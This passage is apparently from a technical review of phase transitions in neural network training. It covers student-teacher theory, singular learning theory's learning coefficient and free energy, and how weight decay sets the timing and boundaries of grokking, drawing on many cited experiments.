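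Their second model, modular addition, makes the balance easy to calculate. Let δ be the fraction of the target that the network still gets wrong. The feature's benefit to a neuron is proportional to δ²/T², while the penalty for the larger weights it requires is fixed. The two must be equal throughout the mixed phase, so δ falls in proportion to the noise level T. According to Rubin and colleagues, the mixed phase begins at T ≈ 0.227 and ends at T ≈ 0.175. Proportionality would lower δ from 1 to 0.77 over this range, and their numerical solution gives about 0.7. Below 0.175, practically every neuron has the feature.

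Each neuron therefore changes abruptly, while the network as a whole changes smoothly. A plot of the network's error shows a kink where the first neurons acquire the feature, followed by a gradual decline, and could easily be mistaken for a second-order transition. A histogram of the neurons' overlaps in a single network would show two separate groups, with neurons moving from one to the other as the noise falls. The tests for abruptness described earlier compare whole networks, so they could miss the abrupt changes in individual neurons. Researchers looking for sudden changes of mechanism should also examine the distribution across units within each network.

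The experiments support this picture for the cubic teacher. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting with 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. Larger networks began to learn the cubic term more sharply at T ≈ 0.18. Past this point, the distribution of overlaps had the predicted extra minima. An infinitely wide network, whose neurons do not learn features, would need about half a million examples to learn the same term.

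Weight decay enters this theory through the Gaussian prior on the weights, whose variance is the noise level divided by the strength of the decay. Rubin and colleagues varied the amount of data, the noise and the width of the network, but not the decay on its own. Two things can still be said about it. They held the prior fixed when they lowered the noise, which requires lowering the decay in the same proportion, so their noise sweeps were also sweeps over weight decay. In addition, the quantity that must exceed a threshold is proportional to the prior variance of the output weights:

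n² · (prior variance of the output weights) / (T²d)

Stronger decay on those weights lowers this quantity, so strong enough decay should return the network to the phase in which no neuron has the feature. This follows from the formula, but nobody has checked it by sweeping the decay strength.

The theory is an incomplete account of grokking because it describes networks at equilibrium, not how long they take to get there, and grokking is by definition a delay in training. To make the mathematics tractable, Rubin and colleagues also replaced sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The figures for modular addition come from solving equations rather than from trained networks, and the calculation adds an unusual penalty on the sixth power of the weights.

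### Wide networks and staircases

Networks can also change gradually because their features have different thresholds, as in deep linear networks. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies this in networks about as wide as their input, with roughly as many examples as weights. It finds that a student with little data learns an approximation to the teacher without aligning any of its neurons with the teacher's. This approximation includes pairwise products of the inputs for ReLU, but is purely linear for odd functions such as tanh. With more data, specialization begins with the neurons that have the largest output weights, since they affect the output most.

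How abrupt this looks depends on the teacher's output weights. If they are all equal, the neurons specialize together in one transition. If they take two sizes, there are two transitions, and the second has only a small effect on the error. If they vary continuously, the theory predicts infinitely many transitions in the limit of a very large network, each involving a tiny share of the neurons.

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculate where the individual steps fall. Suppose that feature i contributes to the teacher's output with weight vᵢ. The best possible student can learn it only if

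(n/d) · vᵢ² / (label noise + remaining error)

exceeds a fixed threshold that depends on the activation function. At the threshold, the overlap between the student's and the teacher's version of the feature jumps from zero to a positive value. The features that the student has not yet learned act as additional noise, so each feature it learns makes the next one slightly easier.

The total error nevertheless follows a smooth power law. If vᵢ is proportional to 1/i, for example, the number of learned features grows as the square root of the number of examples, and the error falls as one over that square root. The error falls in steps, but they become too small to see. Zhao's model of separately acquired skills has the same error curve by assumption, whereas here it follows from the equations of a neural network.

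Separate thresholds for each feature can also produce a smooth curve, without a mixed phase. In the networks of Rubin and colleagues, all neurons have the same threshold, and chance determines which ones acquire the feature. In those of Nguyen and Barbier, each feature has its own threshold, and the network always learns the strongest first. Training several networks from different seeds should distinguish the two cases. With separate thresholds, all the networks would have learned the same features at a given setting. In a mixed phase, the share of neurons that have the feature would be the same in every network, but which neurons have it would vary.

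The evidence for the staircase is good but indirect. Nguyen and Barbier derived it with methods that physicists trust but have not proved for networks of this width. In their simulations of networks with 100 hidden units, the overlaps and errors matched the theory. But the students started with the learnable features in place, so the simulations do not show how many features a student would learn by itself. The jumps require an activation function with no quadratic component, such as tanh. In a simpler problem with a single feature, ReLU produced no transition.

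Reaching a specialized state can be much harder than the equilibrium theory suggests. When the teacher's output weights took only a few distinct values, Barbier and colleagues found that the training time needed for specialization grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Until they specialized, students stayed on a plateau with the same error as the unspecialized solution. The plateaus appeared both in simulated equilibrium sampling and with Adam, and adding weight decay to Adam gave broadly the same results. In large networks of this kind, a sweep over weight decay might therefore show no transition only because every run stops on the plateau.

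## Singular learning theory

The equilibrium theory of students and teachers counts weight settings by their overlaps, which works only for very large networks with random inputs. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, instead counts the weight settings close to a given solution. It covers the case where the amount of data grows while the network stays the same size. The theory gives each solution a measure of complexity, the learning coefficient λ, and predicts how many examples are needed before a complex solution replaces a simple one.

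### Many weights for one function

Classical statistics assumes that different parameters give different predictions. This assumption fails for neural networks. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, and if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights don't affect the output. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) notes that any model with hidden variables or a layered structure violates the classical conditions. Statisticians call such models singular.

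The smallest example is a linear network with two weights, which multiplies its input by w₁w₂. Suppose the correct output is always zero and the squared input averages 1, so the mean squared error is (w₁w₂)². The error is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. Most classical formulas assume a single bowl-shaped valley, which doesn't fit this landscape.

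The learning coefficient describes how quickly the set of nearly perfect weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose error is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(k−1)

where c is a constant and k, called the multiplicity, is a whole number that is often 1. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. A bowl with error w₁² + w₂², for instance, has V = πε, so λ = 1. For the network with error (w₁w₂)² and both weights between 0 and 1, the area is √ε · (1 + ½ ln 1/ε), so λ is only ½ and k is 2. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the bowl's area a hundredfold but the network's only about sixfold.

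The number 2λ therefore acts as a count of the parameters that matter near a solution. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that λ, unlike most measures of curvature, does not depend on how the model is parameterized.

### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It gives every setting θ a posterior probability proportional to exp(−nE(θ)) · φ(θ), where φ is the prior and the error E is the average of −ln p over the n examples. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the total:

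F = −ln ∫ exp(−nE(θ)) φ(θ) dθ

Watanabe's formula says how F grows with the amount of data. In the form that *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives, with symbols changed,

F = nE* + λ ln n − (k − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term

The first term measures fit, since E* is the error of the best weights. The second measures complexity, and its form follows from the volume formula. The posterior concentrates on settings whose error is within about 1/n of E*. These occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ ln n. The third term comes from the logarithmic factor in the volume. The bounded term includes the density of the prior near the solution.

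The same formula applies to any region of the parameter space. A phase is a region with its own lowest error and its own λ. Its posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F), with F calculated over that region alone. If several points in the region share the lowest error, the formula uses the smallest λ among them, according to *Almost Bayesian* (2025).

### When a complex solution takes over

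Suppose that a complex solution has an error 0.01 lower than a simple one, and a λ higher by 5. Leaving out the smaller terms, the free energy of the complex solution minus that of the simple one is

5 ln n − 0.01n

With little data, the logarithmic term is larger, so the simple solution has nearly all the posterior probability. The two solutions are equally probable when n / ln n = 500, which is at about 4,170 examples. The switch is fairly sharp, with the probability of the complex solution rising from 10 per cent about 250 examples before that point to 90 per cent about 250 examples after it.

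The error on new data drops at this point. The free energy is the sum of the errors a Bayesian learner makes in predicting each example from the ones before it, so its slope, E* + λ/n, is the expected error on the next example. Where the two solutions tie, the complex solution's slope is lower by 0.01 − 5/4,170, or about 0.009. This jump in slope makes the switch a first-order transition, although at any finite n the posterior shifts smoothly from one solution to the other.

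The complex solution predicts the next example better from about 500 examples onwards, where 5/n equals 0.01. The posterior switches much later because these better predictions must first offset the complex solution's worse predictions on the early examples.

### Where regularization enters

In this example, only the amount of data, n, changes. Regularization can shift the balance through the prior, a penalty added to the average loss, or the noise level, and their effects differ as n grows.

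A Gaussian prior with variance σ² adds R/(2σ²) to the free energy of a solution with squared norm R. This does not depend on n, so it is part of the bounded term and becomes small relative to the other two terms as n grows. The prior does not normally affect λ. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) states that λ does not depend on the prior wherever the prior is nonzero.

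In ordinary training with an L2 penalty, β usually stays the same however large the dataset. The corresponding posterior is proportional to exp(−n(E + βR)), so the penalty contributes nβR to the free energy. This term grows as fast as the error term, so it can determine which solution has the lowest free energy even with unlimited data. A prior with variance σ² is equivalent to a penalty with β = 1/(2σ²n), so a fixed prior gives a penalty that weakens as data is added, and keeping β fixed requires narrowing the prior.

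Tempering, or raising the temperature T, replaces exp(−nE) with exp(−nE/T). Because n/T takes the place of n, a higher temperature works like a smaller dataset.

The table shows what each of these does to the example, on the assumption that the complex solution's squared norm is larger by 10.

| Change | Free energy, complex minus simple | Complex solution wins above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 ln n − 0.01n | 4,170 examples |
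| Gaussian prior with variance 1 | 5 ln n − 0.01n + 5 | 4,730 examples |
| Penalty with β = 0.0005 | 5 ln n − 0.005n | 9,120 examples |
| Penalty with β = 0.001 | 5 ln n | never |
| Temperature T = 2 | 5 ln(n/2) − 0.005n | 8,340 examples |

Varying β at a fixed n crosses the same boundary in a different direction. With 10,000 examples, the posterior switches from the complex to the simple solution at β ≈ 0.00054. With unlimited data, it switches at β = 0.001, where the two straight lines of loss against β cross in a network without noise. With fewer than 4,170 examples, the posterior favors the simple solution even at β = 0, so no switch occurs.

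The calculation treats λ as fixed, but a penalty with fixed β can also change λ. In the two-weight network, the loss (w₁w₂)² + β(w₁² + w₂²) has a single minimum at the origin, where it is shaped like an ordinary bowl. The penalty removes the flat directions and raises λ from ½ to 1. For weights of ordinary size, this matters only once nβ is well above 1, because a weaker penalty barely restricts movement along the flat directions. Symmetries that leave the squared norm unchanged, such as rotations of a hidden layer in a linear network, remain at any β.

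#### Tempering and exceptions to a rule

The forum post *The generalization phase diagram* describes tempering as a way to find out which parts of a solution are worth their complexity. Its toy task is to recognize exceptional ten-letter strings by their opening letters. With an alphabet of 100 letters, one opening letter marks 1 per cent of all strings as exceptions, 100 two-letter openings mark another 1 per cent, and 10,000 three-letter openings mark another 1 per cent. Learning each class reduces the error by the same amount but takes a hundred times as much memory as learning the one before.

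A program with limited memory could learn half the openings in a class and get half the benefit, so the lowest possible error falls gradually as memory grows. Tempering would produce a more abrupt change, because all openings of the same length give the same benefit per unit of complexity and so become worth learning at about the same temperature. A straight section in the curve of error against complexity is enough to produce a jump, even if the whole curve is convex.

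### A prior with a critical setting

A prior can change λ if it is zero or infinite at the solutions that matter. The best-studied case is a mixture model, which describes data as coming from several clouds of points. *Stochastic Complexities of Gaussian Mixtures in Variational Bayesian Approximation* (Watanabe and Watanabe, 2006) analyses models with more clouds than are needed to describe the data.

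Each cloud has a centre in d dimensions and a share of the data. The prior on the shares is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product of the shares, each raised to the power α − 1. As a share approaches zero, the density goes to infinity if α is below 1, which favours empty clouds, and to zero if α is above 1.

The model can handle a redundant cloud in two ways. Emptying it adds α ln n to the free energy. Keeping it as a duplicate of a useful cloud adds ½ ln n for each of its d coordinates and for its share, or (d + 1)/2 · ln n altogether. The critical setting is therefore

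α = (d + 1)/2

which is 1 for one-dimensional data and 5.5 for ten-dimensional data. At or below this value, the learner drops the redundant clouds, and above it the learner uses them all. As α passes the critical value, the coefficient of ln n stays continuous but its slope changes abruptly, so the transition is first-order in α.

The result is for variational Bayes, an approximation that treats the parameters and the assignment of points to clouds as independent. The theorem gives only upper and lower bounds on the free energy. In simulations with two true clouds and models with up to five, the growth of the free energy agreed with the upper bound. However, every simulation used α = 1, so none showed the switch.

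The effect isn't an artefact of the approximation. Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*, calculated λ exactly for a model that mixes two distributions over c categories when the data come from only one. With a Dirichlet prior on the shares,

λ = (c − 1)/2 + min(α/2, (c − 1)/4)

With five categories, λ rises steadily with α up to the critical value of 2 and stays at 3 from there on.

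A fixed prior corresponding to an L2 or L1 penalty can delay a switch between solutions, but it cannot change any solution's learning coefficient λ. This is because both priors are finite and positive when a weight is zero.

### Transitions in small networks

Liam Carroll tested the theory on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units in his master's thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2021). He varied the task instead of the regularization. In one experiment, both the true network and the model had two hidden units, and Carroll rotated the true units' weights towards each other until a single unit could compute the same function as both. He sampled from the posterior at each angle and found that it jumped to solutions with one working unit before the rotation was complete, when those solutions were still slightly less accurate. A network with one unit needs five parameters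 and a network with two needs nine, so the lower complexity outweighed the loss of accuracy.

In another experiment, Carroll changed the true network until a different arrangement of three units became exactly correct. The posterior began to include this arrangement without a jump, which he classified as a second-order transition. These experiments used a Gaussian prior with variance 1. The one-unit solution was still preferred under a wider prior, but sampling became unreliable, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the prior's strength matters.

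#### Polygons in a model of superposition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared the free energy formula with posterior samples. Superposition means a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The network in this paper compresses six features, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then tries to restore them. Each feature has a direction in the plane, and in many solutions these directions form a regular polygon.

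The network has 18 weights and biases. The six-sided solution fixes all of them except for an overall rotation, so its λ is 17/2 = 8.5. The five-sided solution omits one feature, which frees three more parameters, so its λ is 14/2 = 7. The five-sided solution has a higher error, 0.0687 compared with 0.0482.

With a Gaussian prior of variance 1, these figures imply a switch from five sides to six at n = 601. In the samples, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. This agreement is good evidence that a formula derived for very large n can work with a few hundred examples, at least when λ is known exactly. Chen and colleagues found the samples increasingly hard to classify as n fell below about 400.

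The prior has a substantial effect at this scale. Without it, the formula would put the switch at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues did not study transitions caused by a change in the prior, but their figures allow a rough prediction. With 1,000 examples, the six-sided solution should be favored, but a prior 3.7 times as strong would make the two solutions equally favored. This corresponds to a penalty β of about 0.0019. With unlimited data, the threshold would rise to about 0.0037. These values are approximate because a stronger penalty would also shrink the polygons and restrict some of the free directions. A sweep over β in this model would take little compute and would directly test whether the formula predicts where regularization changes a network's internal arrangement.

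### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transition. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior moves from one phase to another as the number of training samples, n, grows. In a dynamical transition, a single network moves from near one solution to near another during training. The theory predicts only Bayesian transitions, because the free energy formula doesn't include training time.

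Chen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The training error plateaued at the errors of known polygon solutions and dropped suddenly between plateaus, and the estimated λ rose with each drop. From this they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two phases. Free energy calculations supported the hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they saw and were inconclusive for those two.

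Training does not always move to the solution that the formula favors. At 1,000 examples, the formula gives the six-sided solution odds of about 1,700 to 1 over the five-sided one, but gradient descent was never observed to move from five sides to six. Training instead stays in the five-sided solution, which is then metastable.

Grokking poses a problem for the hypothesis. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and squared activations on modular addition, with 100 random seeds. The estimated λ rose to a peak while the networks were memorizing, then fell as they began to generalize. But under the formula, a phase with a lower λ and no higher error has more posterior mass at every n, so no amount of data would make the posterior switch from memorizing to generalizing. On this view, grokking happens when training belatedly leaves a solution that never had the most posterior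 mass.

### Does training follow the posterior?

The most common objection to applying the theory to neural networks is that gradient descent does not sample from the posterior. It follows one path from one starting point and is not guaranteed to visit regions of parameter space in proportion to their posterior probability.

One reply is that training noise moves the parameters much as a sampler would. Cullen and colleagues cite Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), who show that gradient descent with small random batches and a constant learning rate often approximates sampling from a tempered posterior. But the one-way jumps that Wang and Jacot found in linear networks are a counterexample, because a posterior sampler could move in both directions.

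Chen and colleagues rely on the weaker claim that the same special points of the error landscape shape both processes. The posterior concentrates around these points, and training slows down near them. This explains why both processes involve the same polygons, without requiring them to switch between polygons at the same moment.

Cullen and colleagues distinguish which solution the posterior prefers from when training reaches it. They use the theory only for the first, and acknowledge that a full theoretical link between the two is still missing. It is safest to make the same distinction for sweeps over β. The free energy can be used to predict which solution the posterior prefers at a given β and n, but a fresh or annealed sweep may find a different one, for the same reasons that such sweeps fail to reach the minimal loss in networks without noise.

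### Measuring λ at different weight decays

Researchers can't calculate λ exactly for most trained networks, so they estimate it. They sample nearby weights by taking noisy gradient steps from the trained weights, with an added pull back toward the trained weights to keep the samples close. At temperature T, the average error of these samples should exceed the error at the trained weights by λT/n, so researchers can measure the difference and solve for λ.

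Estimates of λ are sensitive to the sampling settings. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at the most singular points, although the true λ cannot be negative. Cullen and colleagues kept the settings fixed and relied on comparisons between networks rather than on absolute values.

The exact formulas for λ do not yet confirm that generalizing solutions are simpler. For addition modulo 53 with 1,024 hidden units, they give a λ of about 80,900 for the generalizing solution and at most about 27,100 for the memorizing one. These values are not comparable, because the memorizing formula holds the first layer's weights fixed and counts only the second layer's. The generalizing value would also be much lower if many hidden units performed the same function. The evidence that λ falls during grokking therefore comes from the estimates.

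Few measurements compare λ across weight decay values. Cullen and colleagues plotted λ during training at several weight decays and found that it tracked generalization in each case, but gave no figures for how the final λ depends on weight decay and claimed no threshold. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that the estimated λ of one block in a network that had grokked differed thirtyfold between training with plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay and training with AdamW. Because the optimizer changed along with the weight decay, the difference can't be attributed to weight decay alone.

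No published sweep appears to measure λ on a fine grid of β with everything else held constant. Such a sweep would have to specify whether the sampling uses the training error or the regularized loss. With the regularized loss, λ could rise with β because the penalty restricts flat directions, even if the network's mechanism stayed the same.

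## Grokking at different weight decay strengths

Researchers have swept weight decay more thoroughly in studies of grokking than anywhere else, sometimes with thousands of small networks, and several papers report a phase transition. But most of these sweeps stop every run after a fixed number of steps and record whether accuracy on unseen data has jumped by then. This can make a smooth change in when accuracy jumps look like a threshold in weight decay strength.

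In this section, the weight penalty is β times half the sum of the squared weights, so each training step shrinks every weight by the fraction ηβ, where η is the learning rate. Defined this way, β equals AdamW's weight decay setting in most software.

### A late jump and a gradual circuit

Nanda and colleagues traced the gradual growth of the trigonometric circuit behind grokking, a year after Power and colleagues first reported the phenomenon. They knew which frequencies the circuit used, so they could measure the network's loss with only those frequencies and again without them. They divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The network first memorizes its training examples. During circuit formation, the trigonometric circuit grows alongside the memorized answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only during cleanup, after weight decay removes the memorized answers.

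Varma and colleagues explained in 2023 why training abandons a solution that already fits the data. According to the summary in *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025), the generalizing circuit is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning it can produce the same outputs with smaller weights. Memorizing requires larger weights with every added example, while the general rule does not. Below a critical dataset size, memorizing therefore requires smaller weights than the general rule. A network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalize if it trains further on a dataset below this size.

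Circuit efficiency also has a consequence for sweeps over β. If a memorizing solution M and a generalizing solution G trade places, as solutions A and B did in the earlier example, they tie at

β = (E_G − E_M) / (R_M − R_G)

where E is the training error and R the penalty. Verma uses this formula to show that a separate memorizing regime can exist. But both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the numerator is close to zero. With enough data, the generalizing solution should then be the better one at almost any positive β. If a sweep shows a threshold at a decay of 0.02 or 0.3, it probably has another cause.

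### Why weak decay takes longer

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the delay with a two-weight model. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has to learn addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example, but only w₁ = w₂ = 1 works for other numbers. With weights of 1.8 and 0.2, the model would output 6.4 for 3 + 5.

Training gets the sum of the weights right within about ten steps. From then on, decay shrinks both weights by the same fraction and the example pushes both back up by the same amount, so only the difference between them shrinks. After k steps, the difference is (1 − ηβ)^k times its initial size, and shrinking it a hundredfold takes about 4.6/(ηβ) steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 460 steps for β = 0.1 and 4,600 for β = 0.01. Training eventually reaches nearly the same solution in both cases, with both weights slightly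 below 1.

The difference never shrinks at β = 0, so with unlimited training the model's only threshold would be at zero. If training stops after a limited number of steps, the threshold appears to be at a positive β that depends on the number of steps.

The same two stages appear in more general settings. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) shows that when decay is very weak, a network first fits the data and then, after a time of about 1/β, starts to drift towards solutions that still fit but have smaller weights. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) measured the rate of the slow stage for 36 combinations of decay, learning rate and momentum, and every rate was within 0.01 per cent of the exact prediction. The paper also shows that momentum makes an L2 penalty act differently from separately applied weight decay. With momentum of 0.95, the slow stage was about 21 times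 as fast under the L2 penalty as under decay of the same nominal strength.

### A budget that looks like a threshold

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers to add and multiply modulo 97 at the same time, with three seeds at each of six weight decay strengths. The table gives the average number of steps until accuracy on unseen additions reached 90 per cent.

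| Weight decay | Steps to grok | Steps × decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 8,100 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 9,800 |
| 0 | none within the budget | – |

For weight decays between 0.1 and 0.5, the product of steps and decay varies only from about 8,100 to 9,800, although the number of steps changes sixfold. The delay therefore grows roughly as 1/β, or slightly faster. When the networks also had to learn a third task, the product for addition was between 13,100 and 18,000 over the same range.

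The grokking times do not support Xu's suggestion of a critical weight decay near 0.3, with a fast regime at 0.5 and above and a slow one at 0.3 and below. Under the 1/β law, reducing the decay from 0.5 to 0.3 should lengthen the delay by a factor of 1.67, which is close to the observed 1.75. At a decay of 1.0, grokking takes longer than the law predicts. Part of the learning may take a fixed time that decay cannot shorten, but three seeds are too few to tell.

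The absence of grokking at zero decay also fits a smooth law, because 1/β goes to infinity there. Xu stopped these runs after between 50,000 and 250,000 steps. If the product stays near 10,000, even a network with a decay of 0.03 would need more than 300,000 steps to grok, so it would have appeared never to grok. A sweep that stopped every run after 20,000 steps would put the boundary between memorizing and grokking at a decay of about 0.4, compared with about 0.18 for 50,000 steps and about 0.04 for 250,000.

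Verma mapped the same boundary with many more networks, using 210 runs at 13 decay strengths. An S-shaped curve fitted to the share of networks that grokked reaches its midpoint at a weight decay of 0.0158 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). Verma also fitted the time to grok with a power law in β − 0.0158, where β is the weight decay. This fit implies the delay becomes infinite at 0.0158, as it would at a true critical point.

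An appendix to the same paper offers a simpler explanation. If the size of the weights relaxes exponentially towards its final value, and has to cover 99 per cent of the distance before training ends, the weakest decay that works is

β = 4.6 / (κηT)

where T is the length of training and κ is a fitted constant for how much AdamW speeds up the relaxation. For 20,000 passes through the data, this gives 0.0124, which is within the confidence interval. The agreement is loose, because κ varied by more than a factor of two across five seeds and moved the predicted threshold between 0.012 and 0.028. But the formula makes the threshold inversely proportional to the training budget, which would not be true of a property of the loss landscape.

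A second sweep by Verma supports this explanation. It covered four arithmetic operations, two network sizes and seven decay strengths, with five seeds for each combination and 10,000 passes through the data. Seven of the 40 networks grokked at a decay of 0.003, and all 40 did at 0.07. In the first sweep, grokking took 1,090 passes at a decay of 0.1. If that time scales as 1/β, the boundary for grokking within 10,000 passes should be at a decay of about 0.011. The fitted boundaries were 0.0077 for the smaller networks and 0.0128 for the larger ones.

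Other architectures trained for equally long had different boundaries. For modular addition, the boundary was at 0.051 in a network without attention, 0.037 in an LSTM (an older type of network that reads its input step by step) and 0.014 in Mamba, a more recent alternative to the transformer. Such differences would be expected if some architectures simply learn the task more slowly than others.

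Near a boundary of this kind, the networks would fall into two groups, those that have grokked and those that have not. Two distinct groups normally suggest a first-order transition, but here they may be the same kind of network at two stages of training. Training the networks that have not grokked for longer would show which explanation is right.

### A theory of the slow stage

Pracher and colleagues derive the 1/β law from how weight decay changes a network's features. Their theory covers networks with one hidden layer and no biases, trained with squared error. They track a single pattern that the network must produce, such as one frequency of the trigonometric circuit. Let y be the size of this pattern in the correct outputs, and let s be the network's strength for the pattern, meaning how far a training step can move the outputs along it.

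The first step concerns the error that remains after the network has fitted its examples. Decay keeps shrinking the outputs, and the error pushes them back. The two balance when the missing part of the pattern is

r = 2βy / (s + 2β)

At β = 0.01, a pattern of strength 1 is missing 2 per cent, while one of strength 0.02 is missing half. Patterns the network represents poorly therefore keep the largest errors, even when every training answer is correct.

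In the second step, the remaining error strengthens the features that would reduce it, while decay weakens them:

ds/dt = a·r − 2βs

Here t is the learning rate times the number of steps, and a is a positive number that Pracher and colleagues treat as constant. Because r is itself roughly proportional to β when decay is weak, decay sets the speed of both growth and shrinkage. Halving β makes the whole process take twice as long. If the network needs a strength of s_g to generalize and starts at s₀, the number of steps for weak decay is

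(1 / 4ηβ) · ln[(ay − s₀²) / (ay − s_g²)]

The theory also explains why accuracy jumps while s grows smoothly. An unseen sum counts as correct only once the right answer's score exceeds all the others. If many sums pass this point at similar values of s, accuracy rises steeply.

#### What happens at strong decay

With unlimited training, the strength s settles at √(β² + ay) − β. If ay = 1, this final strength is close to 1 when the decay β is very weak, 0.62 at β = 0.5, 0.5 at β = 0.75 and 0.41 at β = 1. Suppose that generalizing requires a strength of 0.5. The network can then generalize only when β is below 0.75, however long it trains. As β approaches this cutoff from below, the delay before generalization grows again, but only logarithmically. At still stronger decay, the network retains too little of the pattern to fit even its training examples.

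The circuit's final strength has no jump or kink at the cutoff or anywhere else. The network loses accuracy on unseen sums at the cutoff because the circuit's strength falls below a fixed minimum. If the theory is right, the circuit weakens gradually as β rises, and both boundaries of the grokking regime appear only in the scores.

This smoothness depends on treating a as constant. In a linear network with one hidden layer, a is proportional to the network's output, so the strength reaches zero at a specific β, with a kink there as in a second-order transition. The reduced theory does not determine whether the change is smooth or has a kink in a real network at very strong decay.

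#### How well the grids support it

In the grid of 7,560 networks, the boundary between memorizing and grokking followed the predicted curve at weak weight decay. Pracher and colleagues had fitted the curve's constants to that same boundary, so the result confirms the curve's shape but not its position. The 1/(ηβ) timing of the jump is a better test, and it also appeared in a grid of 1,890 small transformers, even though transformers violate the theory's assumptions. In a separate network trained on addition modulo 97, periodic structure in the features kept strengthening between 3,000 and 20,000 steps, mostly after training accuracy had levelled off.

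However, Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with fixed features have the same 1/(ηβ) timing, as does the two-weight example. The timing is good evidence that the delay varies smoothly with β, but it doesn't confirm their account of how the features grow. It also fits poorly with Ersoy and Wiesner's explanation that noise drives the network's escape over a barrier, because the waiting time would then depend exponentially on the barrier.

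#### Collapse

Experiments have found upper limits at very different decay strengths. Verma's small transformers, with 0.82 million weights, collapsed at a decay of 10. A transformer with 85 million weights collapsed at a decay of 1 by the 3,000th pass through the data. In *NeuralGrok* (2025), a decay of 0.01 prevented a network from even memorizing its examples in all four standard training runs, so the main experiments used 0.001. The arithmetic alone is unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference in these limits, and the optimizer's definition of decay may account for part of it.

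Strong enough weight decay will always make the network collapse, because the penalty outweighs the error, but the collapse need not be abrupt. It is abrupt in linear networks with two or more hidden layers, so collapse is a more plausible place to look for a first-order transition than the boundary between memorizing and grokking.

### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, so decay can't be the only force that drives the slow stage. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a fully connected network grokked with zero decay while the size of its weights kept growing. Much later it lost the ability to generalize, while an otherwise identical network with a decay of 0.01 continued to generalize.

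Weight decay does not always prevent a network from losing accuracy after it generalizes. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 passes, and four of them failed to keep their accuracy, all at decay strengths of 0.5 or more. Training for longer therefore does not fully solve the problem of a fixed budget, because a sweep may then measure some networks after they have stopped generalizing.

Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights is essential to grokking. They first trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then used it as a teacher for a student learning addition modulo 107. They trained the student to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the correct answers. The student generalized quickly without weight decay, even when trained on only 20 per cent of the data, and its weights grew throughout training. They suggest that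 weight decay mainly protects against rounding errors, which can stall training when a network becomes very confident in its answers.

The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, because a teacher that has already learned the rule can pass on information that the correct answers alone do not contain. Without the teacher, networks trained on 30 per cent of the data grokked within 15,000 iterations with a weight decay of 1, but not with zero decay. The zero-decay networks might have grokked with more training.

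#### The size of the weights sets the pace

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained fully connected networks on modular addition and recorded the weight norm at grokking. This norm was always nearly the same for a given task and weight decay, and it fell smoothly from about 63 to 55 to 49 as weight decay rose from 0.3 to 1 to 3. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise found similar norms across five networks, although the activation function changed how long they took to reach them.

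To test whether grokking requires a particular weight norm, Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. For addition modulo 59, the networks grokked at every value they tried, but the delay depended strongly on the norm. At a learning rate of 0.001 and with 16 seeds per setting, the median times were as follows.

| Norm relative to normal | Median steps to grok |
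|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Each 10 per cent increase in the norm roughly doubles the delay before grokking, up to about 1.25 times the normal value. At 1.30 times the normal value, no network grokked within 20,000 steps, and Truong and colleagues at first reported that a norm this high prevents grokking. But with 160,000 steps, every network grokked.

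These experiments also show that grokking does not require the weights to shrink. Decay and rescaling each multiply all the weight matrices by a common factor, so the rescaling undoes the decay almost exactly at each step, yet the networks still grokked. On this view, decay speeds up grokking by reducing the norm. Without decay, the norm stays high or grows, and the delay can be finite but longer than any practical training run.

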